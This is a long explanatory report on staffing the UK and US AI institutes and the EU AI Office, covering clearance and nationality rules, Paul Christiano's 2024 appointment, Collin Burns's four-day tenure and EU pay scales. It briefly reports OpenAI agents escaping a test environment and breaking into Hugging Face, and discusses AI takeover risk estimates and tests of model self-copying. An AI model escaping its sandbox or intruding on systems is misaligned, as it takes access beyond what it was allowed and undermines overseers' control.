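A Canadian who has worked at a frontier lab in London for one year could do technical work at the UK institute under its August 2026 terms after passing the baseline check, perhaps with a Canadian police certificate to cover the time before they moved. They would probably need a new visa, because many foreign employees' visas tie them to a single company. The 2025 terms would have ruled them out for another year. After a second year in the UK they would normally be eligible for CTC and SC, and so for regular work with secret material, but DV would still be about eight years away. As a Commonwealth citizen with the right to work, they would also meet the nationality rules for a non-technical job, but the pay and reward post needed CTC, for which they have not been in the country long enough. The US institute could not hire them through its ordinary adverts.

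The US institute would turn down an Indian national at a San Francisco lab for the research scientist post, even if they had lived in America for a decade and helped to build one of its leading models. Becoming a citizen could take a very long time, since American law caps the share of work-based permanent residence that goes to people born in any one country, and the queue for Indians is among the longest. They might try to contribute as a guest researcher, one of the options in the institute's 2025 call for experts. NIST also places research associates through universities, including on AI projects such as the one on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure in NIST's *PREP Research Associate* (2026). But NIST has reserved at least one AI-related post in that programme for US citizens, so this route may be closed as well.

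The UK institute could consider the same person for technical work immediately. They would need a visa and would have to move, because the adverts offer workplaces only in Britain. With no British residency, they would not normally be eligible for CTC for two years, which puts them at a disadvantage against equally good candidates who are already eligible.

A US citizen without a clearance can work for either institute. When the US institute is hiring, they could study AI systems in real use or manage relations with the labs, but they could not take the cyber or biology posts that need a current TS/SCI clearance unless NIST later sponsored them for one. In London, they could do technical work on the same terms as the Indian researcher. The Indian researcher would qualify for more of the institute's jobs in the long run, because Commonwealth citizens can take its non-technical posts and Americans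 generally cannot. The EU AI Office normally recruits citizens of EU countries, so none of the three could work there without a second passport from an EU country.

### How uncleared staff contribute

Both institutes attach clearance requirements to individual posts, so people without a clearance can still do much of the work. This is possible partly because an unreleased model is normally a company's secret rather than the state's, so a tester needs the company's trust and a confidentiality agreement, but not necessarily a clearance. The UK institute's August 2026 advert offers pre-release access to several companies' models and asks only for the baseline check. Research on alignment, or on tools for running evaluations, seldom needs classified information.

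Classified knowledge matters most when testers have to decide whether a test resembles a real threat. In the US institute's cyber advert, for example, the cleared expert compares the models' abilities with real attackers' methods, checks with other agencies that the test scenarios are realistic, and turns the results into briefings for senior officials. Colleagues without a clearance can build the test environments and run the models. Some tests also avoid exposing the model to classified data, which makes it easier to involve uncleared people.

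The same division of labor would work for biology. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. An uncleared engineer builds the software that asks the model questions and records its answers, and tests it with questions about harmless organisms. A cleared biologist then writes the sensitive questions, runs the test on a secure system, grades the answers and sends the engineer a score.

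The drawback is that the engineer can't read the answers. A surprisingly low score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it refused half the questions, or that the software cut its answers short. Someone who has worked at an AI company could often tell which by reading the transcripts, and might then get the model to perform much better, but the biologist may not notice that anything is wrong. Separating the two jobs therefore makes the institute more likely to underestimate a model, especially in the tests that matter most to national security. Clearing a few engineers to the same level as the biologists would largely solve this, but in Britain DV normally requires ten years of residency, and in the United States even a citizen usually waits months for a top secret clearance.

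## The appointment of Paul Christiano at the US institute in 2024

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became the US institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. His appointment caused more public argument than any other involving a former lab employee at an institute, until Collin Burns was removed two years later. The reported objections were mostly about Christiano's beliefs and rarely mentioned his past at OpenAI.

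### From OpenAI to testing models

Christiano earned a degree in mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a PhD in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. From 2017 to 2021 he worked at OpenAI, where he ran the language model alignment team and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people pick the better of two outputs from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

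Christiano led the research for an influential 2017 paper on RLHF, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. In one of its experiments, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from fewer than 1,000 comparisons. Recognising a good backflip is much easier than writing a formula for one, and the same is true of a helpful answer. AI companies have since used RLHF to make chatbots useful and to train them to refuse dangerous requests, so Christiano helped invent one of the safeguards that the institutes' red teams now try to break.

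Christiano left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that mostly does theoretical work on aligning future AI systems. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, became an independent nonprofit called METR in December 2023. He was a METR board member and technical adviser but is no longer affiliated with it.

Christiano advised the British government before his US appointment. He joined the advisory board of its Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, when the taskforce's new partner, ARC Evals, was still part of the organisation he ran.

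Christiano was also well connected in this small field. While at OpenAI, he wrote a paper with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei about having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Amodei is now the chief executive of Anthropic, and Irving started at the UK institute in the same month that the US institute announced Christiano's appointment. Christiano had been one of the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, and stepped down when he joined the government.

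### The report of a revolt

On 7 March 2024, VentureBeat reported that staff members and scientists at NIST, the institute's parent agency, had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. The choice reportedly came directly from Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, although the post was not a political one.

The evidence for the resignation threats is weak. VentureBeat relied on "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation. It did not say how many people had threatened to resign or whether its sources worked at NIST, though a source inside NIST would have had good reason to keep their employer vague. Ars Technica's April article on the appointment, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, described the opposition as rumours and cited VentureBeat's report rather than sources of its own. There seems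 to be no public record of anyone resigning over the appointment.

Some people at NIST were probably unhappy about the appointment. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy think tank, defended the choice but told VentureBeat that he totally understood why the agency's scientists would be apprehensive. The published evidence supports the claim that some scientists were worried, but not that there was a staff revolt.

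### The 2024 leadership team

Raimondo announced the appointment on 16 April, 40 days after VentureBeat's report. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Christiano would design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on abilities that matter for national security. He would also contribute guidance on conducting these tests and reducing the risks they reveal.

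The institute's director was Elizabeth Kelly, whom the department had named in February along with the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi. Slashdot wrongly reported in its headline that Christiano was running the institute.

| Leader | Role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | White House economic policy |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | OpenAI, then ARC |
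| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | University of Southern California; earlier, defence and intelligence research agencies |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Commerce Department |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford University |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House AI office; earlier, NIST |

Christiano was the only one of the institute's seven leaders known to have worked at a frontier lab, and he had left it three years earlier. A month later, two of the UK institute's four technical leaders were former lab employees, and both had left more recently than he had. Russell is an anthropologist who had managed government research programmes on the social sciences, AI and measuring trust. Latonero had worked on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, its general guide to handling AI risks, and Tabassi had led that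 work. Their backgrounds could have somewhat reassured anyone who feared that newcomers with unusual beliefs were taking over the institute.

### The complaint about a rushed process

One of VentureBeat's sources alleged that the department had rushed Christiano through the hiring process and that nobody had known about it until the day of the report.

Hiring quickly was more or less official policy. NIST was using direct-hire authority for technical posts at the institute, although it is unclear whether it hired Christiano that way. President Biden's executive order on AI had also set tight deadlines for the agency. Kaushik wrote on social media that hiring someone quickly "should be celebrated not frowned upon", because the order's timelines required it.

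The secrecy complaint is harder to dismiss because NIST had already been criticized for a lack of transparency. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the agency, objecting that it had not announced a competitive process for research grants connected with the new institute. One potential recipient was the RAND Corporation, a think tank with ties to effective altruism. Staff who knew about the letter could reasonably have seen an unannounced hire from the same circles as part of a pattern.

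Still, employers rarely tell all their staff about a candidate before settling the appointment, and nothing on the public record suggests that the department broke a hiring rule. The remaining claim is that a cabinet secretary personally chose someone for a non-political post. If true, that would be a fair reason to worry about the institute's independence from the department, whoever she had picked.

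### Effective altruism and longtermism

According to VentureBeat, staff objected mainly to Christiano's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that humanity's long-term future should be a priority. They reportedly feared that these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. Effective altruism had a poor reputation at the time, partly because of Sam Bankman-Fried, its most famous donor, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in a fraud.

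Christiano did have ties to longtermism. EA Forum's *Paul Christiano* lists him as a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that did much to develop longtermist ideas, and as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, later funded Irving's nonprofit Resolution.

The stronger form of the objection is about priorities. Critics of the movement say its interest in human extinction draws attention away from harms that people can already measure, such as bias, misinformation and ordinary cyberattacks. An official with those interests could skew an institute's work by choosing what to test, without falsifying a result. That choice mattered because a budget of about $10 million would not pay for everything.

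But Christiano was not free to set his own agenda. The executive order told NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among other things, and the department included national security in his job description. Kaushik called him "extremely qualified" for these tasks. That is fair if it means he knew how to build a test for a dangerous ability, which few people had done in 2024, but it is a stretch if it means he knew about pathogens or nerve agents, since he is a computer scientist and ARC Evals was best known for testing whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources.

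### The "50 percent" figure

Ars Technica wrote that Christiano was known for predicting a 50 percent chance that AI development could end in "doom". It reported that some critics feared appointing an "AI doomer" would encourage unscientific thinking at NIST.

The figure comes from a 2023 interview on the podcast Bankless. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover that kills many or most people at about 10–20%. He then said that, overall, there might be more like "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. The second estimate assumed that human-level AI arrives, and it included risks other than takeover.

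Christiano gave a fuller breakdown in writing around the same time, and *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* presents it in charts. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15% from systems that humans build and 7% from later systems that those systems build. He added 9% for most people dying in some other way, such as a war that AI had made more destructive, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia. The total is 46%.

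Less than half of Christiano's roughly 50% estimate of "doom" came from AI takeover, and much of it did not involve mass death. He put the chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, with 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes. Many readers of a headline about a 50% chance of doom would have assumed that he meant extinction, which makes his estimate sound more than twice as bad as it was.

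Christiano's estimate was not an outlier in the field either. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) compared his 10–20% with other estimates. The median machine-learning researcher in one survey said 5–10%, people working on AI alignment averaged about 30%, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed to think it was over 90%. These people were not all answering the same question, so the comparison is rough. The philosopher William MacAskill, who popularised longtermism, said 3%. A longtermist therefore need not expect catastrophe, although coverage of Christiano tended to conflate the two views.

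Correcting the number doesn't fully answer the critics, because a 22% chance of AI takeover is still enormous and nobody can measure it the way NIST measures the length of a metre. Christiano more or less agrees that it can't be measured that way. When he published new estimates three years later, he described them as subjective beliefs about roughly how big the problem is, not the output of a precise model (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

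But two testers who put the risk of AI takeover at 1% and 50% would record the same score on a test of whether a model can break into a network if they ran it the same way. They might still disagree about what to test next and how worried ministers should be, which is a good reason to have several people with different views make those decisions.

### Fear for NIST's neutrality

NIST is a standards and measurement agency, not a regulator, and companies accept its guidance partly because they see it as technical and disinterested. Staff could fear that appointing Christiano would damage that reputation even if they thought he was brilliant and honest.

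Kaushik took this worry more seriously than the others. He told VentureBeat that NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded" and was now trying to set up evaluations for hypothetical risks, which was uncharted territory. He thought the Commerce Department's leaders were responsible for keeping appointments true to NIST's methods. He supported Christiano, but if an appointment made "superstar scientists" leave, he hoped Raimondo would weigh what she was losing and reconsider.

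The department never seems to have answered the objections directly. VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but had received no reply by publication. In the April announcement, Raimondo called the new leaders "the best in their fields". Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, presented the mixture of civil society experts, "tech innovators" and scientists as an advantage. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, said their experience would help the institute build a solid foundation. Her endorsement counts for a little more than the others because she ran the agency whose staff were supposedly in revolt, but she reported to Raimondo, and a press release is weak evidence of what laboratory staff thought.

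Christiano's past ties were another possible threat to neutrality, because he was going to test models made by OpenAI, his former employer, and by Anthropic, where he had just stepped down as a trustee. Federal impartiality rules normally cover employers from the previous year, so they no longer applied to OpenAI. The VentureBeat article does not report its sources raising the matter.

### What he did in the post

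The institute's main output in Christiano's first year fits his job description closely. In July 2024 it published its first draft guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of their models. The guidance covered deliberate misuse of models to cause harm. In August the institute signed its first agreements to test company models before release. It also worked with other countries' institutes, and Raimondo launched an international network of them in May, but this work was more Latonero's job than Christiano's.

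This list is some evidence against the fear that Christiano would turn the institute towards speculation about the far future, since a terrorist getting help from a chatbot is a fairly conventional security problem. It is weaker evidence about his influence, because the executive order had asked for this kind of work before he arrived, and someone else in the post might well have produced a similar list.

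The public record of his own contribution is short. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, says he worked on evaluating frontier models, including for abilities with national security implications, and on ways to reduce the risks. The foundation was announcing him as a new board member, but its description matches what the department had said he would do. Most of the detail is probably in the institute's unpublished test reports.

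Christiano also kept his job under a new government, which is more telling. Kelly left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office, having overseen the company agreements and the first tests (Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025)). Reich was back at Stanford by March. Christiano stayed on after the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name that June, and his website gives his role as technical lead under both names. Having made that change, the administration had little reason to keep a supposed doomer unless it found him useful.

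### From technical lead to OpenAI's board

It is unclear when, or whether, Christiano's government work ended. By June 2026 he had moved from technical lead to technical adviser, the title used in MATS's *Paul Christiano*. In August he announced his return to ARC as executive director and planned to spend the next six months mainly on its research.

On 9 September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation described him as still a senior adviser at the US institute, while Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) put that role in the past tense. The Foundation is more likely to be right, because it also announced that, as an adviser, he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from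 all model evaluations, which makes sense only if he was staying.

Because the condition covers rivals' models as well as OpenAI's, Christiano could no longer do the work the department had hired him to do in 2024. An adviser in that position could still help with research methods or general guidance for developers, as long as the work did not involve judging a particular model.

Christiano is the most prominent person to have gone from a frontier lab to an institute and then to a position at the same lab. Unusually, he joined not the research staff but the board that is supposed to supervise OpenAI. When he joined, he criticised the industry, writing that AI companies in general, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Two months later, he told the podcaster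 Dwarkesh Patel that the risk for the next year was more like 10% than 1% (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*).

None of this suggests that he went easy on OpenAI while testing its models. But outsiders have no good way to check, because they would need to compare the institute's unpublished findings on OpenAI with its findings on other companies.

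## The removal of Collin Burns in 2026 and the US institute's staff since 2025

Christiano kept his post when the Trump administration took over, but for a few weeks in early 2025 it looked as if most of his colleagues would lose theirs. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February, and the head of NIST had already gone. Two weeks later, news outlets reported that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, mainly people in their first year. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, noted that most of the institute's staff were in that group.

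### The staff after the change of government

It is unclear how many of them lost their jobs. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official, argued in Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) that even a government wanting a different policy would do best to keep the technical staff. The administration seems to have mostly followed that advice. It changed the institute's name and emphasis in June 2025, but a year later two people familiar with the institute's work told Transformer that the institute was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under President Biden.

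The US institute's size has to be inferred. A comparison with the UK institute suggests around thirty people, or up to 67 if the comparison covers all of the UK's 200 or so staff. That would average five to eleven people on each of its six teams. The staff work in Washington and downtown San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models they test.

The hiring rules suit people from AI companies better than the job title of IT specialist suggests. For a post on the frontier assessment team, NIST did not count education but required a year of fairly senior experience in machine learning or software engineering, which could include unpaid work. A PhD therefore counted only for the practical research it involved, while almost any engineer with a few years at a frontier lab would have qualified. NIST also asked applicants four optional essay questions and made them certify that they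 had not used an AI model to write the answers.

NIST does not publish its staff's previous employers. Christiano and Burns seem to be the only former AI lab employees publicly identified as working at the institute since 2025, and Burns was there for four days. There may well be others, since engineers rarely appear in the press.

Nobody seems to have replaced Kelly permanently for 14 months. In March 2026, the institute's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, introduced its work at a NIST briefing for the agency's outside advisers. The first aim listed was to support the spread of AI through the American economy. Testing American models for dangerous abilities presumably came under the fourth aim, the secure deployment of those models.

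### Four days in April 2026

The next director would inherit a dispute between the government and Anthropic, one of the main companies the institute worked with. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted no such limits. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to AP's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk, which could prevent military contractors from working with it.

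Less than eight weeks later, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher from Anthropic, to run the institute. Burns had worked at OpenAI and then, according to the LinkedIn profile that MeriTalk checked, had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024.

Burns probably started on Monday 20 April, though no public source seems to give the exact date. Transformer reported that he was removed four days into the job, and the news came out that Thursday.

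On 23 April, the conservative news site The Daily Signal reported that the department had picked Burns and then decided "to go in another direction" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In the same story, the department named Chris Fall, an official from the first Trump administration, as his replacement. The site later corrected the article, which had originally said that Burns would leave the institute.

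On 24 April, The Washington Post gave a different explanation. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's report, officials asked Burns to resign, and the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

Less than two weeks after Burns left, the objection to him had begun to look out of date. On 1 May, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that the White House was "inching toward" welcoming Anthropic back because its best models were too powerful to ignore. On 5 May, when the institute announced new testing agreements with other companies, a spokesperson said that its partnership with Anthropic was ongoing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

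### Which account is more likely

The Commerce Department says it selected Fall while Burns was still in the onboarding process. It does not say why it changed its mind, and its account does not rule out an instruction from the White House. The Post reported both a reason and who gave the order, so the department's account could be true but incomplete. The apparent disagreement over whether Burns had started may also be about wording, since a person can be four days into a job and still be onboarding.

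The department had Fall's name ready on the day the story broke, which counts in its favour because that would be quick if it had begun looking only that week. But Fall was a former official with a suitable career, and a government in a hurry could find someone like that in a few days.

What happened in July counts against the department. When Fall resigned, a Commerce official said that his appointment had always been meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*. In April the department had called him the next director and praised his scientific leadership, with no mention of a short stay. It is hard to see why a department would drop a director it had just chosen in favour of a stopgap, unless someone had forced its hand. (The official may also have been putting a better face on an unplanned resignation, in which case this is weaker evidence.)

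Burns's job at Anthropic was on a public profile, so the White House could have learned of it at any time. If it realised only after he started, as in the Post's account, either nobody there had checked the appointment or the Commerce Department had not asked them to. That fits a report by The Information in October, relayed by Reuters, in which a White House official described coordination problems between the White House and the department.

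The one-year impartiality rules were also a respectable reason to hesitate over Burns. He might have had to stay out of matters involving Anthropic until the spring of 2027 unless the department gave him permission, which would have been awkward for the head of a body that tests Anthropic's models. But the department knew where he had worked when it chose him, and neither it nor the White House seems to have cited the rules as the reason for removing him. The Post's explanation is more likely, although Transformer is probably right to attribute the removal only "in part" to hostility towards Anthropic.

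### What the job cost him

The amount of equity Burns reportedly gave up is not public, nor is whether he forfeited unvested shares, sold vested ones, or both.

If Burns had a single Anthropic grant that vested evenly over four years, he would have owned a third of it after 16 months and lost the other two-thirds by resigning. If the whole grant had grown to $44 million, the average holding of an Anthropic employee when the company went public that November, the lost part would have been worth about $29 million. The real figure could be very different, but by comparison, four days' pay at the federal ceiling is about $3,000.

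Burns gave up his shares but was still removed, because the reported objection was to the company he came from. A leave of absence from the company might have let him keep the shares and perhaps return to his old job. It is unclear whether Anthropic offered to take him back.

### Chris Fall's three months

Fall came from MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government, where he had been a vice president for nearly four years. Before that he ran the Energy Department's Office of Science and held posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office. MeriTalk's account of his career includes no time at an AI company.

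| Director | In post | Previous employer | How the job ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | White House | Left soon after the change of government |
| Collin Burns | Four days in April 2026 | Anthropic | Removed; accounts differ |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | MITRE | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Purdue University; also heads NIST | Still in post |

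The institute lost influence while Fall was in charge. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the new testing agreements, without explanation. In June the president signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which companies can show the government a model up to 30 days before its wider release. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, responsibility for the classified testing process went to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA rather than the institute. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

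That month the Commerce Department also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Fall's staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. Transformer concluded that those tests had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among people close to the president. One was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He does not oversee AI testing, but Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to him, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

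The department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting director while continuing to run the agency. The department expected to announce a permanent successor "in the coming weeks", but the post was still empty in November.

### Research that stayed unpublished

In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the institute to pause its public reports on models while they put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo reported that the instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only the participating companies would receive details of the new testing framework.

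In a letter dated 13 August, Congressman Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to give specific reasons by 1 September for the removal of Burns and Fall, the missing web page and the block on publishing (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna noted that the White House had reportedly ousted both. There seems to be no public reply.

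Khanna was most concerned about China. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the institute was supposed to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna complained that it had stopped publishing them. In the same letter, however, he cited a joint British and American assessment from July, which found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks. The institute was therefore still releasing some findings about Chinese models a month after the June instruction, but it had stopped reporting publicly on American models and on political content in Chinese ones.

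This affects recruitment as well as oversight. Researchers at the UK institute can publish, so they can show later employers what they have done. A researcher who spends two years testing American models in Washington may have little work to show employers outside government.

### Who the staff answer to

On paper the chain of command is simple. According to NIST, the institute reports directly to the agency's director, who is Raman.

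In practice the White House may have been involved in running the institute since the spring. A senior Commerce official told The Information in October that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, to co-manage it. That would have been in April, the month Burns arrived and was removed, though nobody has publicly connected the invitation with his removal. The invitation would explain why Cairncross could tell the institute in June to stop publishing. The three senior officials whom the administration planned to move in October were to report to Cairncross and Kratsios. The former officials quoted anonymously in the Associated Press story that ABC News published in November described a wider, informal request to report to a White House office.

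Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law making the institute a permanent part of NIST. A House bill would do this and authorize $20 million a year for the institute. Transformer suggests that the added stability might help it attract talent. Even a permanent institute could lose its director in four days unless the law also limited the grounds for removal.

### Beliefs in 2024, a former employer in 2026

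NIST staff reportedly objected to Christiano, but they could only complain or resign, not remove him. The White House reportedly objected to Burns. That difference in power probably explains the outcomes better than the merits of either complaint do.

Christiano also had a past connection with Anthropic, as a trustee of the body that helps choose its board, but he was still at the institute after Burns was removed, so a link to the company was evidently not enough to force someone out. Christiano's connection was two years in the past and he held a technical post, while Burns had only just left Anthropic and was going to be the institute's public face. There is no public report of the administration removing ordinary technical staff because they had worked for Anthropic.

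Christiano's case suggests that journalists will find old interviews with a researcher who has strong views about AI risk and shorten them unkindly, but that the researcher can withstand this. Colleagues can soon judge the researcher's work for themselves, and an administration with little sympathy for such views kept Christiano on.

A researcher's former employer can remain a liability in a government job because good work cannot change it, and the company's standing with the government may shift within weeks. The US institute signed an agreement with Anthropic in 2024. The president banned Anthropic's products from federal agencies in February 2026, his staff were becoming more favorable to the company by May, and the Commerce Department restricted its models in June. An AI company employee who accepts a government job might find that the company's standing has changed by the time they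 start.

Before resigning, a researcher offered a senior post would be sensible to ask whether the White House has approved the appointment as well as the Commerce Department, and whether their lab would grant leave instead. More junior recruits are less conspicuous but have little protection during the trial year that NIST may require. In deciding whether keeping someone on advances the public interest, the agency may consider the person's performance and conduct, its own needs and interests, its organisational goals and the efficiency of the federal service. It could therefore let a capable researcher go without finding fault in their work.

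## Staffing the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office studies the same kinds of models as the British and American institutes, but it is also a regulator. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, against companies that make general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. It can therefore demand information that other institutes have to ask for. It has many fewer technical staff than the UK institute, partly because EU staff rules make it hard to offer the pay or hiring speed that AI researchers expect.

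### What the office can demand

The rules for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can now demand information and documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and require a company to fix problems. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's owner, Alphabet.

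The office is meant to use its powers in stages. It first asks for documents, such as technical descriptions of a model and summaries of its training data. If these are not enough, or if its panel of outside scientists warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself and ask for the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce it and, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

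These powers are weakest before a model's release, when the UK institute does much of its most useful work, because the AI Act generally exempts companies' pre-release testing. It was therefore unclear whether the office could act when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The European Commission says companies must still notify it once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

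The office's legal powers make friendly contacts at the labs less important, but it still needs people who know how labs work. A company will normally answer only the question it receives, so the office has to know which test results and earlier versions of a model to ask about. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, says in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that someone writing a rule that sets a threshold for computing power needs to understand in detail how companies train and deploy models.

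### Contract agents and temporary agents

The main route for technical staff is a fixed-term job as a contract agent. The European Commission expects to fill about 40 such jobs during 2027 if the budget allows, according to its July 2026 call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office*. The hires would include lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technology specialists. The specialists can come from any of ten backgrounds, including large-scale model training, evaluations and red-teaming, and the security of model weights. The call does not ask for experience at an AI company.

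An applicant goes through these steps:

1. Register in the database of EPSO, the EU's recruitment office.
2. Fill in a separate form for the AI Office (the deadline was 8 September 2026).
3. Wait for a vacancy. The Commission then searches the forms for the best matches.
4. Sit a computer-based multiple-choice test, attend an interview, or both, if invited.
5. Start on a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total.

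Passing the test does not guarantee an offer. Successful applicants also come under conflict-of-interest rules, which the call does not spell out.

Hiring is slow even when vacancies already exist. The Commission opened a call for the first technology specialists in March 2024 and expected to interview candidates from late spring to autumn, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Office is hiring*. Risto Uuk, who works for the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Transformer discloses that the institute also funds its publisher. Two rounds of hiring in 2024 brought in 27 specialists.

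The other route is to become a temporary agent, who fills a vacant post for a set period. The European Commission (2025) set out the terms in an advert for a legal team leader. The Commission gives priority to existing EU officials and people who have passed the EU's general entrance competitions, and can hire an outsider only if none of them is the best fit. The first contract lasts one to three years, starting with nine months of probation, and can be extended once by up to two years.

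Both routes require EU citizenship, thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second. The Commission told Euronews (2025) that it can hire people from outside the EU under certain conditions, but neither advert mentions an exception. Since Brexit, the citizenship rule has excluded most British researchers, including those at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

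The Commission also wants its staff balanced across the 27 member states. Its 2025 advert encourages applicants from 15 underrepresented countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, but reserves no posts for them. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the balance is probably an implicit political wish rather than a firm rule. Transformer reports that seeking this balance has slowed hiring.

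### What the jobs pay

EU pay depends on grade. The monthly figures below are for the first step of each grade and come from the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions of the Officials* (2025). The experience requirements for each contract-agent grade come from the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025), which covers another EU body with the same kind of staff. The sterling figures assume 87p to the euro, roughly the rate in autumn 2025.

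| Route | Grade | Who gets it | Basic monthly pay | Basic yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract agent | 13 | Under 5 years' experience | €4,449 | €53,392 (£46,000) |
| Contract agent | 14 | 5 to 17 years | €5,034 | €60,410 (£53,000) |
| Contract agent | 16 | 17 years or more | €6,445 | €77,335 (£67,000) |
| Temporary agent | AD5 | Usual starting grade | €6,153 | €73,832 (£64,000) |
| Temporary agent | AD6 or AD7 | If the job or labour market justifies it | €6,961 or €7,876 | €83,535 or €94,515 (£73,000 or £82,000) |
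| Temporary agent | AD8 | Very exceptional cases | €8,911 | €106,938 (£93,000) |

A researcher with six years' experience who becomes a contract agent at grade 14 would earn a basic salary of €5,034.18 a month, or €60,410 (about £53,000) a year. That is about £12,000 less than the bottom of the UK institute's lowest band and a little over a third of its top advertised salary, £145,000.

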